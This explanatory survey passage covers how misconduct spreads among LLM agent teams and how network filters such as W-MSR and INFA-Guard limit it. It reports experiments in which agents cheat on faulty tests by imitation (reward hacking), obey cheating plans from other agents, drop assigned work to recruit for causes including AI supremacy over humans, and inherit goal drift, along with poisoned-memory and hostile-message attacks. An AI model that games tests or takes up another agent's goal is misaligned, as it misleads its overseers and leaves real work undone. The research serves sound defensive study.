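More links mean more adopters, even if each agent is no easier to persuade. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026), a third of the exposed neighbours adopted the content whether the first agent had two neighbours or five, so the average number of neighbours that adopted it rose from 0.67 to 1.67.

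Some behaviours may spread to an agent only if it sees examples from several others. Sociologists call this complex contagion. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that contested opinions spread this way among people. Each worker in the testing team reads only one other agent, so a behaviour that required examples from two agents could not pass from W2 to W3.

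In an experiment by Hsu and colleagues, an opinion weakened as it passed along a chain of agents. Three agents in turn judged whether Taiwanese officials should be recalled from office, on a scale from −1 to 1. Ten one-sided social media comments, shown only to the first agent, moved its judgment by 0.171, the second agent's by 0.105 and the third's by 0.078. Every agent also had the official evidence, and the later ones tended to move part of the way back to what they would have concluded from it alone.

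A message that agents only repeat can pass down a chain unchanged. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracked a meaningless random codeword through one-way chains of five agents. After five rounds, 94% to 96% of the agents were repeating it exactly.

### A test that honest code cannot pass

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether agents imitate cheating. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models, and preregistered them by fixing the designs and predictions in advance. (An agent that worked for several rounds counts once for each round.)

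Each agent received a programming problem with a set of visible tests, one of which had a wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly fail the faulty test or report it, but could pass it only by cheating.

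When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record, which showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the software had accepted it. In the first round the record was empty, so the agents had nobody to imitate, but 33% cheated.

Vaid traced these first cheats to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. In the influence graph, this sentence is a stubborn source.

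Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of imitation. The agents' own choices determined which records contained a cheat, and some problems may have tempted everyone who worked on them. A later experiment avoided this by planting the cheats:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
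|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first example of cheating accounts for most of the effect. For GPT-5.6 Terra, one cheat in the record converted about half of the otherwise honest agents. If each further cheat had converted half of the rest, three cheats would have raised the rate to 89%, but it reached only 68%. Some agents therefore seem to stay honest however many examples they see, and the formula for repeated exposure overestimates how far cheating spreads among them.

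Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The imitation effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two small open models. However, about 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so most of the detailed results describe that model.

### Whether agents copy the method or the permission

A cheat in the record shows an agent how to pass the test, and the label "accepted" suggests that the team tolerates cheating. Vaid separated these effects by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. When the cheat was labelled accepted, 96% of agents copied it. The rate fell to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Permission therefore matters, but most agents copied the cheat without it.

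In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and decided whether to accept it. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected ones stayed visible in the record, which let the cheating spread. Of the workers who then saw a cheat there, 34% cheated themselves.

In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code rather than copying a teammate's, so a search for duplicated code might miss this kind of imitation. Vaid also measured activity inside Llama 3.1 8B that appears when the model reads that cheating is allowed. On a scale where 0 is the level for an agent working alone and 1 is the level for an agent with explicit permission, the activity was 0.49 when the model saw a cheat labeled as accepted and 0.35 when it saw the same cheat without labels. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that the label increases the activity.

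Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came before the system accepted the cheat. After a teammate posted a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record showed as accepted. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A warning placed in the record instead of the chat, just above the honest agent's code, made almost no difference.

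### How long the habit lasts

Vaid then gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Among the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty.

Both problems were part of one conversation, so the first cheat was still in the text the agent was reading. The change in the agents may therefore not be a lasting one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Liu's GPT-4o agents lost the other agents' influence in the same way. The carry-over seems to depend largely on the text, so clearing an agent's context between tasks should remove most of the effect.

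### One cheater among 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, with no labels. One scripted agent cheated in every round, and 64 scripted honest agents always submitted correct code. In some networks an agent's neighbours were linked to each other, and in the rest Vaid shuffled the links at random.

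When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, the share was 12% at the end. Cheating reached 34% of agents in the random networks and 26% in the clustered ones, but there were too few networks to be confident that the difference was real.

Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Imitation would produce this pattern, but the planted cheater can't have started all the cheating, because only six of the 191 unscripted agents (about 3%) were its neighbours, and 11% of agents were already cheating in the first round.

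Some of the other cheating probably began with agents that had watched honest teammates fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated when the record was empty. Some agents may also have cheated independently because they shared the same model. In a repeated game that Anthropic ran, agents on the same model all settled on one strategy and betrayed each other at the same time.

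The cheating did not survive a change of task. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

### When cheating grows and when it dies out

In Vaid's experiments, the cheats came from standard models. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) instead trained small coding models with a leaky test program as the source of reward, and the models learned to fool it. The researchers then gave the models' code to other agents as examples for new tasks.

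After seeing ten examples from the most contagious source, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77% and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. In the naming game, strong models usually led weak ones, but here a model with 14 billion parameters led some of the strongest models then available, probably because its examples were useful to them.

These rates also show why Vaid's results don't establish that one company's models are safer. A Claude model was among the most likely to copy here, and an OpenAI model was among the least. GPT-5.5 also cheated when its first attempt failed and it could try again after reading the test results. It did so in up to 29.5% of cases, depending on whose code it had seen.

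Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare cheat will spread along a line of agents. Let x be the fraction of cheats among the submissions that pass the leaky test. Each agent reads k of these submissions, so when x is small, the chance that one of them is a cheat is about kx. If the agent then cheats with probability θ, it produces a new cheat with probability kxθ. Its chance of passing honestly is u, so the fraction of cheats among the next passing submissions is about

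(kθ/u) x

Cheating grows if kθ/u is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1, where k is the number of submissions each agent reads, θ is the chance of copying a cheat, and u is the honest success rate. Suppose each agent reads five submissions and has a 10% chance of copying a cheat. On easy tasks, where agents succeed honestly 80% of the time, the ratio is 0.625 and cheating falls by over 90% in five steps. On hard tasks, where they succeed honestly 30% of the time, the ratio is 1.67 and cheating soon takes over. Honest work makes later agents less likely to cheat because it gives them something else to copy, and hard tasks produce less of it.

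The experiments fit this pattern. Honest solutions generally diluted the cheats over the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro agents cheated more and more along the chain, even though the model that started the cheating took part only in the first step. Comments defending the cheat also became more common and more persuasive.

A cheater can also gain influence over agents that never copy it. Hu and colleagues asked orchestrators to assign tasks among four coders, based on each coder's past submissions and test results. Cheating had improved one coder's record, so several orchestrators chose that coder more often than they chose an honest version of the same model, in effect raising their listening weight on the cheater.

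### How the layout changes the damage

Security researchers have found similar patterns when an attacker supplies the bad content. Jing and colleagues describe how one compromised agent's message can harm the whole system, because other agents forward it, summarise it or store it in shared memory. The damage is especially hard to undo once the message is in shared memory.

Hubs spread bad content furthest. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), false claims spread least in rings, further in fully connected networks and furthest in networks with a few dominant hubs. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) found that false claims from central agents spread quickly and widely, while those from agents at the edge often reached only a few neighbours.

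However, teams with the same type of layout can allow different amounts of damage. In the codeword experiment, one star-shaped team ended with 42% of its agents repeating the word and another with nearly 100%. The two teams ran on different software, which may have passed on different amounts of each message.

Researchers have also disagreed about which layout is safest. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) found that faulty agents lowered accuracy by about 5.5 points in hierarchies, 10.5 in flat teams and 23.7 in chains. The models it tested are now far out of date. In *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), flat teams completed 53% of tasks when messages were faulty, while chains and hierarchies completed about 3%.

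The two studies agree more than their rankings suggest. In the 2024 hierarchies, the agent at the top saw several versions of the answer from agents doing the same work. In the 2026 flat teams, an extra direct link delivered the evidence even when the main route had corrupted it. In both cases, the safer team had a second copy that the fault hadn't affected. A second route carrying the same corrupted message would expose the receiving agent to the error again without giving it anything to check the message against.

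Most of these experiments last a few rounds, so they show little about misconduct that spreads over weeks through stored files. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers by the part of the system at risk and how quickly the threat acts. Only 6.3% of the entries deal with slow-acting threats to groups of agents, to the wider tool ecosystem or to the governance of these systems.

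### Copied behaviour, obeyed instructions and adopted objectives

There is strong evidence that agents copy misconduct and carry out bad instructions from other agents. The evidence that they adopt another agent's objective is weaker and depends heavily on the model.

Vaid's agents had been asked to pass the tests, and seeing a cheat showed them another way to do it. They copied the behaviour, but nothing suggests that they adopted a new aim. The effect of having seen a cheat mostly disappeared once a fresh agent took over.

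Hu and colleagues tested obedience by letting the same cheating source write plans for honest coders to carry out. Comparing this with their imitation experiment shows that a model can resist one route and not the other. Each coder had one attempt at each task:

| Model | Cheated after seeing ten examples | Cheated when following a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 13% |
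| Qwen3 235B | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 0% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 16% |

With an honest planner, all five rates in the last column would have been zero or near zero. Llama 3.3 did not copy the cheats it saw, but it carried out some of those it was told to write. Testing only imitation or only instruction would therefore mislead operators about how easily a bad agent could lead this model to cheat.

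Papadopoulos and colleagues came closest to showing that objectives can spread. They gave one agent in a team of six coding agents a cause and a drive to recruit others to it. The causes ranged from protecting whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. In some runs, the other agents stopped their assigned work, started projects for the new cause and recorded their commitment to it in their memory files. The harmful causes spread less easily. Gemini 3 Flash agents took up both harmful and benign causes, but Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up only the benign ones. Agents also adopted the cause much less often when the first agent could reach them only through one intermediary.

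In a second setup, agents met in pairs and kept their files but not their conversation after each meeting. The researchers then asked them questions designed to draw out support for the cause, such as a request for help arguing against a friend who thought China was superior. Some agents still argued for the cause after ten handoffs, long after the first agent had left. In other chains, agents kept recruiting each other at the same rate while the cause itself faded. One message about the rights of AI systems turned into a general promise to take other agents seriously.

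Even when the message spread, it is hard to tell whether the agents had adopted an objective or were following an instruction. Agents passed the message on 55% of the time if they had saved it in the file that supplies their standing instructions, but only 17% of the time if they had saved it elsewhere, so they were partly following instructions they had written for themselves. Papadopoulos and colleagues also had to search for messages that would spread this well, and a short warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all of the spread.

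Agents can also inherit another agent's drift from its goal without anyone recruiting them. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximise the profits of a simulated fund while messages urged them to favour low emissions. Of the models tested, only GPT-4o-mini drifted when it handled the task from the start. But when other models took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had drifted, several continued the drift, including Qwen3 235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal.

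Some of the models failed without adopting a wrong objective. In a version where the goal was supposed to switch from low emissions to profit, most of them recognised the change and invested new money for profit, but never sold the low-emission shares they had inherited. An operator who asked such an agent what its goal was would get the right answer while most of the fund was still invested according to the old goal.

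## Filtering rules and network designs that limit one agent's influence

A stubborn W1 that demanded 300 hours of testing pulled the planner up to 106 hours, even though an equally stubborn critic insisted on 9. If the planner had ignored the highest figure above its own in every round, it would have ended at 9. To use this rule, it would have needed to know that at most one of its sources was bad, but not which one.

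*A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2024) sorts defences into two families. Some identify bad agents and isolate them, which takes a lot of information and is hard in a large system. Others filter what every agent receives, without identifying the bad ones.

### Dropping the extremes

The best-known filter is W-MSR, short for weighted mean-subsequence-reduced. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, designed it for agents that know only what their own sources tell them. Its one setting, F, is the number of bad agents to withstand. In every round, each honest agent

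1. sorts the positions it has heard from its sources,
2. drops the F highest of those above its own position, or all of them if there are fewer than F,
3. drops the F lowest of those below its own position in the same way, and
4. averages its own position with whatever remains.

The weights in the last step again add up to 1, and none may fall below a fixed minimum.

Suppose P, C, W1 and W2 all read one another, F = 1, and each agent gives equal weight to everything it keeps. W2 is bad and repeats "300 hours".

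| Round | P | C | W1 | W2 (bad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 30 | 300 |
| 1 | 13 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 300 |
| 2 | 17.3 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 300 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 300 |

In the first round, C receives 0, 30 and 300. It drops 0 and 300 and averages the 30 with its own value of 9. The honest agents settle at 19.5 hours, whereas with plain averaging they would all end up at 300.

Bad agents cannot push the honest ones outside the range they started in. If an agent keeps a bad source's figure that is above its own, it must have dropped F figures at least as high. At most F of its sources are bad, including the one whose figure it kept, so at least one of the dropped figures came from an honest agent. The bad figure therefore lies between the agent's own figure and that honest one. The same reasoning applies to figures below the agent's own.

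Inside that range, W2 still has plenty of power. If it repeats 0 instead of 300, the team settles at 3.75 hours.

### When the filter blocks honest agents

A filter can also stop honest agents from agreeing. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram, 2022) gives an example in which every agent is honest. Eight agents form two groups of four, and each agent reads everyone in its own group and one partner in the other. One group starts at 0 and the other at 30. With F = 1, every agent drops its partner's value, the only one that differs from its own, so no agent ever changes its value.

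By the usual measure this network is well connected, since an attacker would have to remove four agents to split it. What it lacks is robustness, a property that LeBlanc and colleagues use to say when the filter works. Write N_i for the set of agent i's sources. A graph is r-robust if, for every two non-empty sets of agents with no member in common, at least one of the sets S contains an agent i with at least r sources outside S:

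|N_i \ S| ≥ r

In the example, each agent has only one source outside its group, so the graph is only 1-robust. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) explains that in a sufficiently robust graph, new information always reaches at least one of any two groups, which prevents this kind of stalemate.

Robustness is a stronger form of the earlier condition that a graph has a single dominant component. The two conditions are equivalent when r = 1, because two dominant components would be two separate sets with no outside sources. An r-robust graph keeps a single dominant component even after every agent drops up to r − 1 sources. Any agent that had r sources outside its set still has at least one, so no two separate sets can both lack outside sources.

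### How robust the graph must be

W-MSR drops at most 2F sources per agent, up to F above the agent's own position and up to F below. A (2F+1)-robust graph therefore still has one dominant component after every round of filtering. Sundaram and Gharesifard use this to prove that the honest agents reach agreement. When an honest agent keeps a bad source's figure, their proof replaces that figure with a weighted average of two honest positions, one on either side of it. The resulting table of weights includes only honest agents, who have a single dominant component among themselves, though its members may change from round to round.

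This guarantee holds when each honest agent has up to F bad sources, so a large team can contain many more than F bad agents. It holds even if the bad agents are Byzantine, meaning they can tell different listeners different things. (2F+1)-robustness is sufficient but not always necessary, although for every F there is a 2F-robust graph on which the filter does not bring the agents to agreement.

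Weaker attackers, called malicious agents in the literature, must send the same position to all their listeners. If the whole team contains at most F of them, the honest agents reach agreement, whatever their starting positions, if and only if the graph is (F+1, F+1)-robust.

To define this, let X_S be the agents in a set S that have at least r sources outside S. A graph is (r, s)-robust if every two non-empty sets S₁ and S₂ with no member in common meet at least one of these conditions:

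- X_S₁ = S₁, so every agent in S₁ has r outside sources
- X_S₂ = S₂, so every agent in S₂ has r outside sources
- |X_S₁| + |X_S₂| ≥ s

The number s is needed because a bad agent may be the link between two groups. If at most F agents in the two sets have enough outside sources, an attacker can take over those agents and keep their values fixed. The remaining members filter out everything from outside their own set, so the two groups never agree. If there are F + 1 such agents, at least one must be honest, because the attacker can control at most F.

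### Four agents, five agents and the testing team

A team of four agents that all read one another withstands one malicious broadcaster because its graph is (2, 2)-robust. Of any two non-overlapping sets of these agents, the smaller has at most two members, each with at least two sources outside the set. The graph isn't 3-robust, because splitting the team into two pairs leaves every agent with only two sources outside its pair.

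With five agents, the smaller set still has at most two members, but each member now has at least three sources outside the set. The network is therefore 3-robust and meets the stricter condition for F = 1. It stays 3-robust if it loses one two-way link.

According to Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, no graph of n agents can be more than ⌈n/2⌉-robust, where the brackets mean rounding up. This gives the smallest team that can meet each condition:

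| F | Smallest team that is (F+1, F+1)-robust | Smallest team that is (2F+1)-robust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 13 |

Lee and Panagou note that determining a graph's robustness is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large graph. For a team of about ten agents, though, a computer can try every pair of sets.

The original testing team fails both conditions. *Resilient Consensus Against Mobile Malicious Agents* (Wang, Ishii and colleagues, 2020) lists the minimum number of sources that robustness requires, which works out to 2F per agent for the exact condition and 2F + 1 for the stricter one. Every member of the testing team has only one source. With F = 0, W1 follows the planner's figure, whatever it is. With F = 1, W1 discards the planner's figure whenever it differs from its own, so it stays at 30 hours forever.

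The filter also blocks a lone orchestrator that tells workers at 30 hours to go down to 3, because it treats the orchestrator exactly like an attacker. With F = 1, a worker lowers its figure only if at least two sources send it a lower one. *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values* (2018) gives conditions under which a W-MSR network can still follow a leader to a value the leader chooses.

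### Filtering when agents have objectives

Agents with objectives can apply the same filter before they average and take their step. Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that under either robustness condition, the honest agents agree and end up between the lowest and highest of their own ideal points, whatever the bad agents do. (The costs and step sizes must meet much the same conditions as before.)

A sufficiently connected testing team will settle somewhere from 0 to 30 hours. The result may not be the best compromise, because any method that always found the optimum would let a single liar steer the group.

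Protecting against bad agents can leave an honest minority with no influence and put the group far from the best compromise. In one of Sundaram and Gharesifard's examples, three quarters of the agents want 0, the rest want another value, such as 40 hours, and no agent in the majority reads more than one from the minority. The compromise that minimizes the total squared distance from what the agents want is 10 hours. But any method that keeps the group within the honest range, with up to one bad source per agent, must settle at 0, because the agents can't rule out that the whole minority is bad.

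A malicious agent can also control which honest agents influence the group. Sundaram and Gharesifard describe five fully connected agents with F = 1. Three have an ideal of 0, one has an ideal of 9, and the fifth is malicious. While the malicious agent copies the majority, the honest dissenter has the highest figure, so the majority discards that figure and the group drifts towards 0. When the malicious agent reports a figure above the dissenter's, the majority discards the malicious figure and uses the dissenter's again, so the group moves up. By alternating between the two, the malicious agent keeps the group's figures swinging forever, although they always stay between 0 and 9.

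### What changes when the messages are text

Numbers on a line have a highest and a lowest. Plans, code and arguments don't, so there is no obvious extreme to drop.

Splitting a message into several numbers and filtering each one separately gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose one honest agent proposes no testing and a release today, and another proposes 30 hours of testing and a release next week. Filtering hours and dates separately could leave the team with 30 hours of testing and a release today, which nobody proposed. Filters that avoid such combinations need many more positions to compare. Pirani and colleagues report that when each position consists of d numbers and there are f bad agents, an agent needs at least (f + 1)(d + 1) positions, or 18 for one bad agent and eight numbers. Programs that turn text into numbers usually produce hundreds per message.

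Shared errors are even harder to handle. The theorems assume at most F bad agents, but if one model runs every agent, a fault in that model makes them all bad at once. The model's bias also doesn't arrive in a message, so the filter can't remove it.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats a model's errors as non-malicious faults, so a majority vote needs 2f + 1 agents to withstand f errors, instead of the 3f + 1 needed against attackers. How much the vote helps depends on whether the errors are independent. If three agents are each wrong 10% of the time and err independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If half of each agent's errors are shared by all the agents, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time, and adding more agents that share those errors never brings the rate below 5%.

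Filters also discard honest outliers, which matters more for a working team than for a set of thermometers. A tester that finds a serious flaw may be the only agent asking for more time. A filter that removes lone dissenters would also have removed the single warning from an honest agent that, in Vaid's experiments, kept most of the other agents from copying a cheat.

### Trials with language model agents

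Language model agents often fail to agree even without a filter or an attacker. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) had groups of 4, 8 or 16 Qwen3 agents try to agree on one number that none had a reason to prefer. Larger groups did worse, and so did groups whose prompts mentioned possible attackers. Adding one attacker made the success rate collapse.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, filtered the proposals that such agents see. Fifteen honest agents running on Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50, while attackers tried to split them by pushing towards the two ends of the range. Before each honest agent saw the others' proposals, software removed the highest and lowest ones, as many from each end as there were attackers. Unlike W-MSR, this filter does not take the agent's own position into account. The table gives the share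 of ten trials in which all the honest agents ended on the same number. Temperature sets how random a model's output is.

| Temperature | Two attackers, no filter | Two attackers, filter | Four attackers, no filter | Four attackers, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

In theory, fifteen honest agents can reach agreement despite up to seven attackers, so the failures without a filter come from how the models update, not from a lack of honest agents. More rounds didn't help, but filtering did. Even with no attackers present, agreement rose from 60% to 100% when software removed the six highest and six lowest proposals, so part of the benefit comes from showing each agent a narrower set of numbers.

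The attackers were easy to stop because they pushed towards the extremes, which this filter removes by design, and they didn't know about the filter. Anand and Pappas point out that an attacker that stays within the range of the honest agents' values could evade it. They also measured only whether the agents agreed, and counted agreement on any number as a success. On a densely linked network where not every agent read every other, the agents mostly agreed within the guaranteed limit even without the filter, so it added little.

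*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to written answers. Each agent uses its own model to score its sources' answers from 0 to 1, drops up to F of those that score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. Because agents drop only from the bottom of the ranking, an (F+1)-robust graph is enough to keep a single dominant component.

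They tested the filter on teams of seven, with four strong agents, two weak ones and one attacker that always reported full confidence. In a fully connected team, the strong agents' accuracy on maths problems fell from 81% to 78% with the filter, and from 81% to 50% with an earlier method that trusts each agent's self-reported confidence. On commonsense questions, it fell from 83% to 82% with the filter and from 85% to 17% with the earlier method. But the weak agents improved less on the maths problems with the filter, from 26% to 34%, compared with 23% to 49% with the earlier method.

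Scoring has two weaknesses as a defence. An agent that shares an attacker's mistake will give the attacker a high score. The agent's model also has to read the attacker's text to score it, so hidden instructions in that text might influence the model. Anand and Pappas's software removes numbers before they reach the model, which is safer but only possible because numbers are easy to sort.

In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025), workers answer at the same time, separate evaluators rank the answers independently, and a rule designed to withstand bad evaluators combines the rankings. The design has no leader because a series of bad leaders could force the team to start over repeatedly.

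### Finding the agents that an attacker has turned

Filtering leaves bad agents in place. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, January 2026) presents a method that tries to find and repair them. It distinguishes attackers from infected agents, which start with a correct answer and switch to a wrong one after reading an attacker's messages.

Infected agents go on spreading the error even after the attackers are dealt with. Zhou and colleagues found that dealing only with the attackers led to a higher share of bad responses after three rounds than dealing with the infected agents too, by 11 percentage points in one type of attack and 30 in another.

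INFA-Guard works in three steps:

1. It converts each agent's messages into lists of numbers. A neural network that takes in the team's graph looks at the latest message, the change since the one before and the average so far, then estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected.
2. It checks those estimates against the graph. An infection must come from a neighbour, so an agent that looks infected but has no suspicious neighbour is either a false alarm or a sign of a missed attacker nearby.
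3. It replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least like one, and has a language model rewrite the infected agents' replies. All the links stay in place.

The table shows the percentage of agents that gave wrong or malicious responses after three rounds in teams running on GPT-4o-mini. G-Safeguard is an earlier system that detects attackers and cuts their links.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
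|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading prompts, commonsense questions | 59.3 | 31.7 | 23.3 |
| Misleading prompts, general knowledge | 41.0 | 17.5 | 15.0 |
| Misleading prompts, maths | 18.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Malicious use of tools | 67.5 | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| Poisoned memory | 38.3 | 18.0 | 6.1 |

Across these five attacks and the same five on Qwen3-235B, INFA-Guard lowered the rate by an average of 33 percentage points compared with no defence. A rival defence, AgentSafe, did better against tool attacks on Qwen3 (0.3% versus 3.7%). Without retraining, INFA-Guard also cut the rate from 20.9% to 9.1% in teams of 20 agents and from 17.3% to 9.2% in teams of 50.

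Some of the improvement may have little to do with catching attackers. GPT-4o, a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, rewrites the replies, and its prompt instructs it to give the correct answer. Having a stronger model correct a weaker one's answers would raise scores even without an attacker. INFA-Guard also needs labelled examples of attacks for training and at least one round of messages before it can act.

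The guard also changes the influence graph. It monitors every agent and can replace any of them, so a compromised guard could take over the whole team.

In related work from control theory, Wang and colleagues study an attacker that moves from agent to agent and leaves false positions in their memories. An agent recovering from infection can't trust even its own position, so their filters may drop that too. In a fully connected team, withstanding one such attacker takes four agents if the recovering agent knows it was infected, because it can then stay silent for a round, and five if it doesn't know. A language model agent with an attacker's text still in its context probably doesn't know it was infected.

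### More sources or fewer return links

Operators can limit a bad agent in two quite different ways. They can cut the links that lead from it to the others, or they can give every agent enough independent sources to filter it out. The two approaches protect against different agents:

| Design | One bad worker | One bad planner | Honest workers' views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original testing team, one-way links | sways W3 at most | captures everyone | don't count |
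| All five linked, filter with F = 1 | shifts the result within the honest range | shifts the result within the honest range | count, unless they are outliers |
| Five linked planners, workers read three each, filter with F = 1 | sways nobody | shifts the result within the honest planners' range | don't count |

Cutting return links takes little effort and requires no assumption about how many workers are bad, but it doesn't protect against a bad planner, and it keeps workers' corrections from reaching an honest one. Adding sources protects against up to F bad agents anywhere in the team, but each extra link gives an agent more text to process.

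The last design in the table combines the two. Five planners that all read one another are 3-robust, and adding a worker that reads three of them keeps the graph 3-robust, even if no other agent reads the worker. With 100 workers, this takes 320 arrows, compared with 10,920 if every agent read every other agent. The design requires five planners that don't share the same faults, so five copies of one model wouldn't work.

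The planners in this design still learn nothing from the workers. A team could give them facts without the workers' opinions by having a program run the software's tests and report the results to every planner. W-MSR might discard such a report as an outlier, so the planners would have to exempt it from filtering. Lee and Panagou mention designs with trusted agents of this kind, which need fewer links for the same protection. But anyone who can alter the test program can then send unfiltered reports to every planner and, through the planners, influence the whole team.
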